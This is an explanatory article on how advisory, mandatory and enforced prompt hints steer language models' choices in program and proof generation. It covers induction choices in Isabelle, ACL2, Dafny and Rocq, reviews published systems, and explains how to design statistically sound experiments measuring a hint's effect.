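# Advisory and mandatory prompt hints in code and proof generation by language models

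## What is an advisory hint, and how does it differ from a mandatory one?

An advisory hint is text in a prompt (the input given to a language model) that recommends an approach without requiring it. Many different programs or proofs can be correct for the same task, and users often prefer one of them. A programmer may write "consider dynamic programming here", and a proof-search tool may list lemmas (facts already proved) that look relevant. Hou (2026), in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover*, used the wording "Prefer using … if applicable" for such a list.

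The programmer could also turn the recommendation into an order, "use dynamic programming", which makes it a mandatory hint. In an enforced choice, the software around the model fixes the decision, so the model has no alternative.

A hint's effect is easy to overestimate. If a programmer asks for dynamic programming and gets it, the model might have used it anyway, and it may not have improved the program. Evaluating a hint therefore requires separate evidence on whether the output matches the hint, whether the hint caused the match, and whether the result improved.

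### How a hint acts on the output

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the steps. From its context, which holds the prompt and everything the model has written so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

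P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting outside the model. The decoder, the routine that picks the token, draws one at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the context, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the context up to that point. It is usually written P(y | task, hint) because the task and the hint are part of every context and can change every score.

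A low temperature concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high temperature spreads it out. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the top token. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a customer-support program chooses its next move from four candidates: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, the program has a 64 percent chance of looking up the order and a 20 percent chance of escalating the case.

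Now suppose someone adds "consider escalating" to the prompt, and this raises the score for escalation by exactly 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The size of the shift is invented, but the rest follows from the formula.

| Temperature | Chance of escalation without the hint | With the hint | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 9% | 41% | 33 points |
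| 1 | 20% | 41% | 21 points |
| 2 | 25% | 36% | 11 points |

At a temperature of 1, the hint doubles the chance of escalation, but a lookup remains the most likely move. Under greedy decoding, the hint appears to do nothing, because escalation's score of 2.35 is still below the lookup's 2.5. If the hint had added 1.2 instead of 1, greedy decoding would have switched from never escalating to always escalating. The same wording can therefore look useless, moderately helpful or decisive depending on the decoding setting.

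Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical outputs either. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness that designers introduce through sampling from the randomness of the implementation, which persists at zero temperature. Hydari and Iqbal trace some of the implementation's randomness to how servers batch requests and to low-level numerical routines. Zero temperature is also not always available. Anthropic returns an error for any request to its Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models that sets a non-default temperature.

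### A choice that shapes a whole proof

Two outputs from the same prompt nearly always differ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. Most of the differences among them are trivial, and the interesting ones are high-level choices that shape the whole output. Formal proof has some very clear examples of such choices.

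A proof assistant is software, such as Lean or Isabelle, that checks every step of a formal proof. A person or model writes the proof using tactics, which are commands that each tell the proof assistant to carry out one step. Many proofs about lists begin with a tactic for induction. To prove a statement for all lists by induction, one proves it for the empty list (the base case), then assumes it holds for some list and proves it for that list with one more element at the front. The assumption is called the induction hypothesis. In Isabelle, the tactic `apply(induction xs)` starts such a proof on the list xs and leaves the two cases as goals.

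But which list should the proof use? Nipkow (2021), in *Programming and Proving in Isabelle/HOL*, takes the function append, which joins two lists and which Isabelle writes as @. Two equations define it:

- [] @ ys = ys
- (x # xs) @ ys = x # (xs @ ys)

The symbol [] stands for the empty list, and x # xs is the list xs with the element x in front. Both equations take apart only the first list and leave the second unchanged.

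The statement to prove is that the placing of brackets makes no difference:

(xs @ ys) @ zs = xs @ (ys @ zs)

Induction on xs works. In the base case, xs is empty, and the first equation reduces both sides to ys @ zs. In the step, x # xs replaces xs. On the left, applying the second equation twice moves x to the front, giving x # ((xs @ ys) @ zs). On the right, applying it once gives x # (xs @ (ys @ zs)). Apart from the leading x, these are the two sides of the induction hypothesis, which completes the proof.

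Induction on zs gets stuck. The base case is (xs @ ys) @ [] = xs @ (ys @ []), and neither equation applies, because no append in it has a first list of known shape. It needs a separate lemma, xs @ [] = xs, which Nipkow proves by an induction of its own, on xs. Even with that lemma in hand the step fails. The goal there is

(xs @ ys) @ (z # zs) = xs @ (ys @ (z # zs))

and the new element z sits inside a second argument, where the definition of append cannot reach it. Nothing moves z out of the way, so the hypothesis, which concerns zs alone, never comes into play. Further lemmas about adding an element at the end of a list could rescue the attempt, but proving those means induction on the first list after all. (Induction on ys fails in much the same way: the inner append on the right unfolds, and then xs blocks everything else.) The theorem is just as true whichever variable the author picks,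 but only one of the three choices makes the proof short.

Nipkow's rule of thumb is to do induction on the argument that the function recurses on. Boyer and Moore (1975), in *Proving Theorems About LISP Functions*, had already built this rule into an automatic prover. The prover first tried to evaluate the statement and kept a list of the terms on which evaluation got stuck. For this same theorem, with lists A, B and C, it listed A twice, B once and the compound term (APPEND A B) once. It chose A for the induction "by popularity" and completed the proof.

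### Measuring the influence of a hint

To count such choices, one needs a rule that assigns a label to each output. Call it c(y). For the append proof, c(y) could be the variable in the first induction command. For a program it could be the algorithm family, which is harder to read off and may take a human judge or a second program. The probability of a label is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that carry it, however much they differ in other ways. The steering effect of a hint is then a difference:

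steering effect = P(c | task, hint) − P(c | task)

The second term describes what the model does with no hint in the prompt. The label it produces most often is its default choice.

Suppose a model does induction on xs in 90 of 100 proofs without a hint, and in 93 of 100 with the hint "prefer induction on xs". The outputs match the hint 93 percent of the time, but the steering effect is only 3 percentage points. Suppose a different hint, "prefer induction on zs", raises the use of induction on zs from 1 proof in 100 to 41. Most outputs don't match this hint, but its steering effect is much larger, at 40 points. It is also harmful, because those 41 proofs are the ones likely to get stuck. The steering effect can't be measured from a single output because it depends on the distributions of outputs with and without the hint.

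Research on proofs and programs often measures the quality of results with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. This share depends heavily on k. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) used 1,024 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.6 as its baseline. It reported gains from pooling attempts made at temperatures between 0 and 1.2, but the pool was also much larger, with 1,024 attempts at each temperature.

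A hint can reduce the variety of a model's attempts, which can lower its score on measures that count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose 60 percent of a set of problems can be solved only with approach A and the other 40 percent only with approach B. A model that picks between them at random on each attempt, and always carries out its choice correctly, solves 50 percent of the problems in one attempt (pass@1) and 99.9 percent within ten (pass@10). A hint that makes it choose A every time raises pass@1 to 60 percent but lowers pass@10 to 60 percent as well. Reporting only one of these figures would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the hint for some users.

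### Advisory, mandatory and enforced

All three ways of pressing for induction on xs fit the append proof.

| Degree | Prompt or mechanism | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory hint | "Prefer induction on xs if applicable." | The choice of induction and the rest of the proof |
| Mandatory hint | "You must prove this by induction on xs." | The choice of induction and the rest of the proof |
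| Enforced choice | Software writes `apply(induction xs)` as the first line, and the model continues from there. | The rest of the proof |

The last column has the same entries for the advisory and the mandatory hint because a mandatory hint is still only text. The word "must" affects the output in the same way as "prefer", by changing token scores. It may well change them more, but how much more has to be measured, and nothing in the sampling procedure checks whether the output complies.

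Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own. Users can put standing instructions in a file that loads at the start of every session. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), an instruction such as "never do this" works most of the time but can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file that the agent reads contains hostile instructions. For anything that absolutely must not happen, Anthropic recommends permissions or hooks instead. A hook is a command that the surrounding software runs at a fixed point, for instance before each of the agent's actions, and it can block the action. Anthropic says that a hook makes certain an action will happen, while an instruction leaves the choice to the model. However, some kinds of hook use a model to make the decision, so their outcome can vary even though they always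 run.

A system can also enforce a hint inside the decoder by setting the probability of every token that would begin an unwanted choice to zero and rescaling the rest. Some common sampling methods already do this to all but the top few tokens. Other systems let the model write freely and filter the output afterward. Hou's prover prompts the model to write only proof commands of certain forms, then discards any line that does not start with an approved prefix. The instruction makes usable lines more common, and the filter guarantees that no others get through.

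When the software fixes a choice completely, P(c) is 1 by construction and the steering effect is 1 − P(c | task). Compliance is guaranteed, so the only open question is whether the choice was a good one. Blocking one option is weaker because the model can still choose among the others.

If a teacher will reject any program that is not recursive, then "write it recursively" is part of the task and not a hint, however polite the wording. The three degrees apply to approaches that a correct answer does not require.

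### Hints before language models

Theorem provers accepted hints long before language models could be prompted, and the word already covered both suggestion and enforcement. Otter and its successor Prover9 search for proofs by deriving new clauses (statements of the form "this or that or not the other") from old ones, and the order in which they process clauses largely determines whether they find a proof in reasonable time. Robert Veroff added hints to an early version of Otter. In the Prover9 manual (2009), a hint is a clause, and a derived clause matches it if it is at least as general. By default, Prover9 selects available matching clauses first, starting with the lightest, and exempts them from the size limits that would otherwise delete them. When a clause matches a hint that has been matched before, Prover9 adds a penalty of 1,000 for each earlier match, so that clauses matching unused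 hints are selected sooner.

Any clause can serve as a hint, even a false one, because Prover9 never assumes it. The hint affects only what the search does with clauses it has derived by valid steps. Veroff used this in a method called "proof sketches", which proves easier variants of a hard conjecture and then supplies the steps of those proofs as hints for the original. These hints are close to advisory hints in a prompt, because the search may end in a proof that uses none of them. But Prover9 applies a published priority rule, whereas nobody can predict how much a sentence in a prompt will change a model's scores.

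ACL2, a prover descended from Boyer and Moore's, handles induction differently. Its *Induction* page explains that, without a hint, the recursive functions in a statement determine which inductions the prover considers. The term (append x y) leads ACL2 to consider induction on x, the list that append takes apart, but only if x is a variable. In the associativity theorem, the last list is never the first argument to append, so ACL2 would not consider induction on it.

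A user can override this with an `:induct` hint. According to ACL2's *Introduction-to-hints*, the prover then goes into induction immediately and takes the scheme from the hint rather than from the statement. Writing `:induct (true-listp zs)`, which names a function that recurses on zs, would commit ACL2 to the unproductive induction on the last list. The goals left over do not inherit the hint, so the prover's ordinary heuristics could still start a new induction on them and perhaps recover from the bad choice. An older manual page, ACL2's *HINTS*, adds that when a hint contains several recursive terms, those heuristics merge the candidate inductions into one. Even so, an `:induct` hint is mandatory despite its name, because ACL2 has no option to disregard it.

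## Do hints steer a model's choice of induction?

ACL2 users can name the induction that a proof should use, but hints for language models are often less direct. Isabellm, a theorem prover that Hou presented in January 2026, gives a language model a list of possibly useful lemmas before the model plans a proof. Hou writes that such hints often affect high-level choices, "such as selecting an induction principle or reusing a characteristic lemma". This is plausible, but Hou gives no figures to support it.

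No published experiment appears to have given a model the same theorems with and without a hint about induction and counted which inductions it picked. Nearly all related experiments measure only whether the proof succeeded.

### From a goal to a hint

Isabellm has two layers, a planner and a stepwise prover. The planner prompts the model for a proof outline in Isar, Isabelle's language for structured proofs. The outline can leave gaps, marked `sorry`, and the prover then tries to fill each one with a few tactics. The outline usually includes the main induction. An Isar proof by induction opens with a line such as `proof (induction xs)`, which determines the cases below it.

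The planner collects hints from two places before it requests an outline. It opens the goal in a minimal Isabelle file, has Isabelle print the proof state, and extracts the names of assumptions, local facts and lemmas from the current context. It also consults a lexicon, which Hou built from large collections of Isabelle proofs by recording which lemmas appear in successful proofs of goals that contain a given token, such as the name of a function. Each pairing of a token and a lemma has a weight, and a lemma's score is the sum of its weights over all the tokens in the goal:

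score(h) = Σₜ w(t, h)

Take the goal length (rev (xs @ ys)) = length xs + length ys, where rev reverses a list. The token length occurs three times, and rev and @ occur once each. If the lexicon gives the lemma `length_append` a weight of 2 for length and 3 for @ (these weights are invented), the lemma scores 3 × 2 + 3 = 9. The planner keeps the lemmas with the highest scores, merges them with the names from the proof state, removes duplicates and cuts the list to a fixed maximum. When it has to cut, it typically favors the names from the proof state. The prompt then contains a line like this:

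`HINTS: Prefer using length_append, length_rev if applicable.`

With this line in place, the planner samples several outlines at each of several temperatures. Hou adds the hints before sampling so that they can influence the structure of the whole proof, including the induction variable. Once the model has written `proof (induction xs)`, a list of lemmas can affect only what comes after it.

However, only a few Isabelle lemmas are induction principles. One is `rev_induct`, which lets a proof about all lists start from the empty list and add elements at the end instead of the front. A hint that names `rev_induct` directly suggests a way to do the proof, while a hint that names an ordinary lemma such as `length_append` can change the induction only indirectly, if the model favors proofs in which that lemma would be useful.

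This indirect influence could also do harm. In the append example, the lemma xs @ [] = xs is useful only if the induction is on the wrong list. A lexicon of this kind could well rank the lemma highly because it is about append, and a model that followed the hint might then pick the induction that gets stuck.

### Other explanations for the same behavior

Hou does not compare outlines with and without hints, so it is hard to know how much of the observed behavior comes from the hints. They name lemmas from successful proofs of similar goals. The better the planner is at finding relevant lemmas, the more often the model would probably have used them without the hints, which leaves less room for the hints to steer it.

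One of the proofs that Hou prints shows the difficulty. The theorem is that multiplying every element of a list by c multiplies the product of the list by c to the power of its length:

prod_list (map (λx. c * x) xs) = c ^ length xs * prod_list xs

Isabellm's proof begins with induction on xs. Almost any competent prover would make the same choice, whatever the prompt contained, because xs is the only list in the statement and all the list functions recurse on it.

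Isabellm also ranks its sampled outlines, and each outline's score includes a bonus for the number of hinted lemmas it contains. Hou caps this bonus at the maximum length of the hint list. No outline can use more hints than the list contains, so the cap never takes effect, and every additional hinted lemma raises the score.

Suppose that 30 percent of outlines use a certain lemma whether or not the prompt mentions it, so the hint has no steering effect. Suppose also that the planner samples four outlines and, because of the bonus, picks one with the lemma whenever there is one. All four outlines lack the lemma in 0.7⁴ = 24 percent of cases, so the chosen outline uses it in the other 76 percent. With twelve outlines, the figure would be 99 percent. Anyone who looked only at the chosen outlines might attribute the increase to the prompt, although it comes entirely from the ranking.

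The same ranking can change the induction. Suppose half of the outlines use induction on xs and half use induction on ys. The lemma appears in 50 percent of the outlines with induction on xs and in 10 percent of those with induction on ys, which again makes 30 percent overall. Among outlines with the lemma, 83 percent use induction on xs, compared with 36 percent of outlines without it. Picking from four outlines as before gives induction on xs in

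0.76 × 83% + 0.24 × 36% ≈ 72%

of cases, up from 50 percent, even though the hint had no effect on what the model wrote. In Isabellm the bonus is only one of several terms in the score, so the real shift would be smaller than in this example. Hou doesn't report how large it is.

An induction in a finished proof may come from the stepwise prover rather than the model. When its search stalls, the prover adds ready-made commands such as `apply (induction xs)` to the model's suggestions and fills in variable names from the proof state.

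To test this directly, an experimenter could switch the hints off, leave everything else unchanged, and record which induction each sampled outline uses before the ranking step. This would require little new tooling, because the planner already has settings for the sources of hints and the limits on their number, and the system already logs hint use.

### Strategies for finding lemmas

Other researchers have put whole proof strategies into prompts and measured the results. In *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (March 2026), Feng, Shen and colleagues used a language model to help an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. To prove a property, one gives the solver the relevant definitions and the property's negation. If these can't all be true, the property holds. Some solvers can also carry out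 inductions, but they often fail because they lack a necessary lemma.

Feng and colleagues' tool, LLM4Ind, has the model propose the missing lemmas. It rejects the whole batch if any lemma has a syntax error, repeats the goal or visibly contradicts the definitions. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the lemmas would be enough to prove the goal. The tool then tries to prove each lemma by the same method.

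The tool uses two prompts. One gives the model a step-by-step procedure. The model identifies the goal and the relevant definitions, works out whether the base case needs a lemma, and then rewrites the left side of the inductive case until it reaches the right side. It outputs any step it can't justify as a conjecture.

The running example is the theorem that x·y = y·x, where the definition of multiplication is 0·y = 0 and (x + 1)·y = x·y + y. The inductive case goes as follows:

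- (x + 1)·y = x·y + y, by the definition
- x·y + y = y·x + y, by the induction hypothesis
- y·x + y = y·(x + 1), which the model can't justify

The last line becomes a conjecture. It would complete the proof, but the solver cvc5 could not prove it in 20 minutes. A second round of the same procedure produces another conjecture:

(y·x + x) + (y + 1) = (y·x + y) + (x + 1)

The other prompt is looser. It offers common ideas for finding lemmas, such as proving something stronger than the goal, or replacing a term that appears on both sides with a new variable. Here y·x appears on both sides. Replacing it with t gives

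(t + x) + (y + 1) = (t + y) + (x + 1)

which no longer involves multiplication, and the solver can prove it directly. In this example the looser prompt finishes what the step-by-step procedure began.

Feng and colleagues tested the tool on 706 problems. As a baseline, they prompted the model for helpful lemmas without suggesting how to find them. The tool could query the model up to six times with this naive prompt, or up to three times with each of the two strategy prompts.

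| Model | Solved with naive prompt | Solved with both strategies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 379 | 525 | 21 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 365 | 521 | 22 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 371 | 514 | 20 points |
| GPT-5 | 450 | 552 | 14 points |

Without a language model, cvc5 solved 293 problems and another solver, Vampire, solved 343. Naively asking Qwen for lemmas raised the total to 86 above cvc5's, and the two strategies added another 146. Random variation can't account for a gap that large, because when Feng and colleagues repeated the full method three times at each of four temperatures, the totals at any one temperature differed by at most nine problems.

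But Feng and colleagues tested the two strategies only as a pair, so the results do not show whether the strict procedure or the looser advice contributed more to the gain. Part of the gain may also come from variety, because three queries with each of two prompts may produce a wider range of lemmas than six queries with one prompt, even if neither strategy is particularly good on its own.

The experiment also provides very little evidence about the choice of induction. In the step-by-step prompt, Feng and colleagues tell the model to assume that the solver already knows the induction scheme. The model works through an inductive case to find lemmas, but the solver carries out the induction. The researchers measured the number of problems solved.

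### Strategies for verifying programs

Program verification involves a similar choice. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks programs against their specifications. For a loop, the verifier usually needs a loop invariant, a property that holds when the loop starts and after every pass. Proving an invariant is an induction on the number of passes, with the start of the loop as the base case and a single pass as the inductive step. Choosing an invariant therefore amounts to choosing an induction hypothesis.

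In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eight expert-written proof strategies for this task. None is specific to a particular program.

Four of the strategies make the model spell out facts that are obvious to a person but that the verifier may not use on its own. For example, a loop may have established a result for a[..a.Length], the part of the array a up to its full length, while the specification concerns a[..], the whole array. The strategy is to assert after the loop that the two are equal. Similar strategies cover sequences that a loop builds up, recursive functions applied to a growing part of an array, and sets.

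The remaining strategies are closer to a choice of induction. One is to check that an invariant holds when the loop starts, which is the base case. Another is to replace a complicated invariant with a stronger, simpler one. A third is to add an exception for boundary cases, such as an input of zero. The last, for recursive functions that accept both negative and positive numbers, is to use an ordering in which turning a negative number into a positive one counts as progress, so that Dafny can prove the recursion ends.

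On DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, DafnyPro verified 86.2 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85.7 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Banerjee and colleagues attribute 10.0 and 10.9 percentage points of these results to the hints, or roughly 80 programs each. Another DafnyPro component, which removes unnecessary invariants, added about 3 points.

Their figures for a smaller benchmark, HumanEval-Dafny, are harder to interpret than those for DafnyBench, which are a safer guide. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they credit the hints with 33.6 points and the removal of invariants with 12.3, or about 46 points together, but in the text they give a total improvement of only 14 to 16.

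Banerjee and colleagues again measured success. They do not report how often the model adopted a suggested strategy, or how often it would have done the same thing without the suggestion. For some strategies this would be easy to count, for example by checking whether each program contains the line asserting that a[..] equals a[..a.Length].

DafnyPro also uses its hints at a different point from Isabellm. The model makes its first attempt without hints, so it always tries its default choice first. If that attempt fails, the system retrieves relevant strategies and adds them to the prompt along with the failed attempts, up to a limit of ten attempts. The gains on DafnyBench show that hints can help the model succeed after a failure, but not whether the same hints would help on the first attempt, where they might replace a choice that would have worked.

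### Successful proofs and good choices

The success rate is a poor substitute for measuring the choice of induction, because a model can choose well and still fail. In *SCOPE* (2026), a model planned a chain of proof steps for each of 218 problems and then wrote out the full proof. It chose the correct first step every time and the entire correct chain for 117 problems, including all 13 that required nested inductions (one induction inside another). None of the 218 written proofs passed the checker.

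*SCOPE* traces these failures to the numbers in the proofs. Every number has to be correct, so if the errors are independent, the chance of a valid proof is the product of the chances that each number is correct. If a proof contained 100 numbers and the model got each one right 96 percent of the time, fewer than 2 percent of proofs would be valid. A hint that improved such a model's plans would not change its success rate.

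Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe Adapt, a system that writes proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, in *Adaptive Proof Refinement with LLM-Guided Strategy Selection*. When a proof fails, a model decides whether to invent new lemmas, search for existing ones or rewrite the proof. Lu and colleagues give induction on the wrong variable as a reason for rewriting it. They judge these decisions by the share of theorems that the system eventually proves. They acknowledge the same problem in their evaluation, calling this metric indirect, since a good decision can still end in a failed proof.

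Some of their prompts include the proof of a similar theorem, which is a kind of hint about structure. In one example, the proofs of two theorems about comparing numbers both use induction on n and then split into cases on m. A model that sees one of these proofs could copy the induction for the other.

Lu and colleagues ran a simple repair loop with and without this sort of context, which also included relevant lemmas. On a set of 1,720 theorems, the loop proved 503 without the context and 549 with it, a gain of 2.7 percentage points. Again, there is no count of how many proofs changed their induction.

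They manually reviewed 100 theorems that Adapt failed to prove and found 9 cases in which the model did not use lemmas that were in the prompt. The instructions for a first attempt tell the model to use as many of the supplied lemmas as possible, so relevant hints can go unused even when the wording is fairly insistent. Because the review covered only failures, it does not give an overall rate at which the model ignores hints.

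The effect of hints on success also depends on the model. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) evaluated models on advanced mathematics problems in Lean and found that guidance in ordinary language helped general-purpose models but sometimes made models specialized in formal proof worse. One possible explanation is that specialized models have learned to work from prompts in a narrow format and cope badly with extra text. DafnyPro's result comes from two general-purpose models by the same company, so it may not carry over to a dedicated prover.

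### Proofs from definitions and induction alone

An older experiment looked at the form of the proofs as well as their correctness. In *Direct Induction Proof Challenge*, presented at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ando, Mineshima and Okada (2025) asked models to prove 20 statements about addition and multiplication using only definitions and induction, with no outside lemmas. Some statements need nested inductions. By their count, a direct proof of a × b = b × a goes four levels deep.

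The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, all long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Each model saw two sample proofs, both about addition. Of GPT-4o's 20 proofs in plain English, 5 were correct and kept to the rules. Under relaxed criteria, which allowed some additional facts and less direct arguments, 14 were correct, so 9 of those 14 did not follow the instruction about method.

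A common mistake was to use the wrong definition of addition. The problems defined it by recursion on the first number, with succ(a) + b = succ(a + b), where succ(a) is the number after a. GPT-4o often used a + succ(b) = succ(a + b) instead. That rule is also true, but under the given definition it needs a proof. Many textbooks and Lean use it as the standard definition, so the model may have used the version it had seen most often.

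This matters for induction because the definition determines which variable is convenient to induct on. That is usually the first number with the definition in the problems, and the second with the more common definition. A model that reverts to the familiar definition could also revert to the familiar induction, even when the prompt contains everything it needs to choose a better one.

Ando and colleagues came closer than the other researchers to measuring how a proof proceeds, but they did not measure the effect of a hint. Every prompt for this task contained the restriction, so it is unknown how often the models would have used direct induction without it. The restriction was also part of the task, since a proof that broke it did not count as a direct proof. It required induction but did not suggest which variable to use.

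### A note about a failed induction

The closest thing to a hint about a specific induction is a note that a model writes after making a bad choice. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) describes ReCent-Prover, another system for Rocq. The paper discusses tactics that Rocq accepts but that make the goal harder or even impossible to prove. Induction is a typical case. Rocq reports an error if a command is invalid, but it doesn't warn about an unhelpful induction.

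The example comes from CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness. The theorem is about data items placed one after another in memory. Two lists of items, l1 followed by l2, are correctly aligned from position pos exactly when l1 is aligned from pos and l2 is aligned from where l1 ends.

The model began with the commands `intros l1 l2 pos` and `induction l1`. Induction on `l1` is the right choice, but the first command had already fixed `pos`, so the induction hypothesis covered only that one position. In the inductive step, the list has an extra item at the front, so the remaining items start at a later position and the hypothesis does not apply to them. Starting the induction before fixing `pos` solves this because the hypothesis then holds for every position.

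ReCent-Prover has the model review certain risky tactics after it proposes them. For an induction, the model considers whether the variable is suitable and whether the hypothesis is general enough. In the CompCert example, the model flagged the induction, and the system discarded the commands and added a note to the next prompt that the hypothesis was too weak because the induction lacked the appropriate generalization. The model's next attempt was a complete proof.

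That is a clear case of a better induction following a written comment about induction, but it is only one case. Both attempts used induction on l1, and how much the hypothesis covered had to change.

Sun and colleagues also tested the review step on 200 theorems with OpenAI's o4-mini, using two ways of retrieving lemmas and sample proofs for the prompt. One searches for text similar to the current goal, and the other has the model write a plan and then searches for material that fits it.

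| Retrieval method | Proved without review | Proved with review |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text | 118 | 130 |
| Model's plan | 128 | 138 |

The review step raised the number of theorems proved by 12 in one setting and 10 in the other. But the review also covers tactics other than induction, including ones that apply a lemma or introduce an intermediate claim, and Sun and colleagues do not say how many of the extra proofs involved a corrected induction.

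The review step also combines two changes, removing the bad commands and adding a note about them to the prompt. Removing the commands lets the model choose again, and with random sampling it might choose better the second time without any advice. Isolating the note's effect would require discarding the same commands in both conditions and showing the note in only one.

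## How can influence be measured when the same prompt gives different outputs?

Suppose ReCent-Prover made two more attempts at the CompCert theorem, one with the note about the weak hypothesis in its prompt and one without, and only the attempt with the note succeeded. This would not establish that the note helped, because the same result would occur a quarter of the time if every attempt had a 50 percent chance of success with or without the note.

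To find out whether a hint has influence, an experimenter has to sample many outputs with and without it, label the choice made in each, and check whether the difference between the two groups is larger than chance would produce.

### What to compare

For the append theorem, an experiment could have four groups of prompts, or arms.

| Arm | Line added to the prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
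| No hint | None | The default choice |
| Placebo hint | "This lemma belongs to project 58291." | The effect of adding any text |
| Hint | "Prefer induction on xs if applicable." | The effect of the advice |
| Wrong hint | "Prefer induction on zs if applicable." | The effect of bad advice |

The steering effect is the difference between the hint arm and the no-hint arm. The placebo arm shows how much of that effect comes from the hint's content, because even irrelevant text can change a model's choices. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) had 15 language model configurations write programs for tasks that allow several algorithms, and varied one line of context in the prompt. On a task about Fibonacci numbers, 35 percent of programs used a memory-saving algorithm when that line was absent, compared with 68 to 84 percent when it contained a meaningless identifier.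 Without a placebo arm, a hint recommending that algorithm could have seemed very effective even if its content had no effect.

The wrong-hint arm is most useful when the correct hint recommends the model's default choice. If a model already does induction on xs in 90 percent of proofs, a hint for xs can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points, even if the model always follows it. A wrong hint for zs can change the choice in far more proofs, and testing it also shows whether the model follows bad advice as readily as good advice.

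Two more checks test the experiment itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an evaluation method by Kaplan that includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, which are changes with a known effect. In a hint experiment, the null test would be a second no-hint arm. If the two no-hint arms differ by 20 points, a 20-point difference between hint and no hint is weak evidence that the hint had an effect. The positive control could be an enforced choice of zs, for which every output should be labeled as induction on zs.

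The experimenter should send the requests for all arms in random order, since the model or its server load may change from one day to the next. Narula and colleagues suggest that the model behind the interface may have changed between two sets of their runs. In their main experiment, they gave GPT-4o the Fibonacci task five times with a prompt casting it as a computer science professor. Two programs used matrix exponentiation, two filled in a table, and one used plain recursion. In a separate set of 20 runs with the same cue, all 20 programs used the memory-saving algorithm. If one set had been the hint arm and the other the no-hint arm, the difference would have looked like a large steering effect.

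Labels should also come before any ranking of the outputs, since a bonus like Isabellm's can favor outputs that match the hint.

### How many samples are enough?

The usual calculation starts with two error rates. The significance level is the chance of reporting an effect when there is none, typically 5 percent. Power is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, typically 80 percent. If the rate of a choice is p₁ without the hint and p₂ with it, and p̄ is their average, the number of samples needed in each arm is approximately

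n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. For a rise from 50 to 65 percent, the numerator is about 3.81 and the denominator is 0.0225, which gives 170 samples per arm.

| Rate without hint | Rate with hint | Samples per arm |
|---|---|---|
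| 50% | 90% | 20 |
| 50% | 65% | 170 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 |
| 90% | 93% | 1,356 |

The number of samples needed rises steeply as the effect shrinks, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Large effects can be detected with few samples, but detecting the effect of a hint toward what the model mostly does anyway takes over a thousand samples per arm. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing model evaluations, includes this kind of calculation and a simulation for cases where the samples are not independent.

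To show that a hint has no meaningful effect, the experimenter has to decide in advance how small an effect would be negligible and then show that the data rule out anything larger. A statistically nonsignificant result alone does not show this. When rates are near 50 percent, estimating the difference to within 5 percentage points either way takes about 770 samples per arm.

### What happens with five samples

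Experiments with language models often use far fewer samples. Suppose each arm has five outputs and the model makes a certain choice half the time in both, so the hint does nothing. The two arms match exactly in only 25 percent of experiments. They differ by one output, or 20 points, in 41 percent, and by 40 points or more in 34 percent. With n samples per arm, the average size of the gap is

C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ

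where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to pick n items from 2n. For n = 5, this is 252/1,024, or 24.6 points. A researcher who reported the size of the gap without its uncertainty would, on average, credit a useless hint with an effect of about 25 points.

A significance test protects against this mistake, but with samples this small it rarely detects a real difference. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, the result is significant only if the counts differ by at least four outputs out of five. If the hint really raised the rate from 50 to 65 percent, the test would detect the increase only about 3 percent of the time.

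The problem gets worse when a researcher tries several hints and reports the largest gap between any two. The table gives the average gaps when the true rate is 50 percent in every arm.

| Samples per arm | Gap between two arms | Gap between the highest and lowest of five arms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6 points | 50 points |
| 20 | 12.5 points | 26 points |
| 35 | 9.5 points | 20 points |
| 170 | 4.3 points | 9 points |

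With five arms of five samples each, picking out the extremes produces a gap of about 50 points from nothing.

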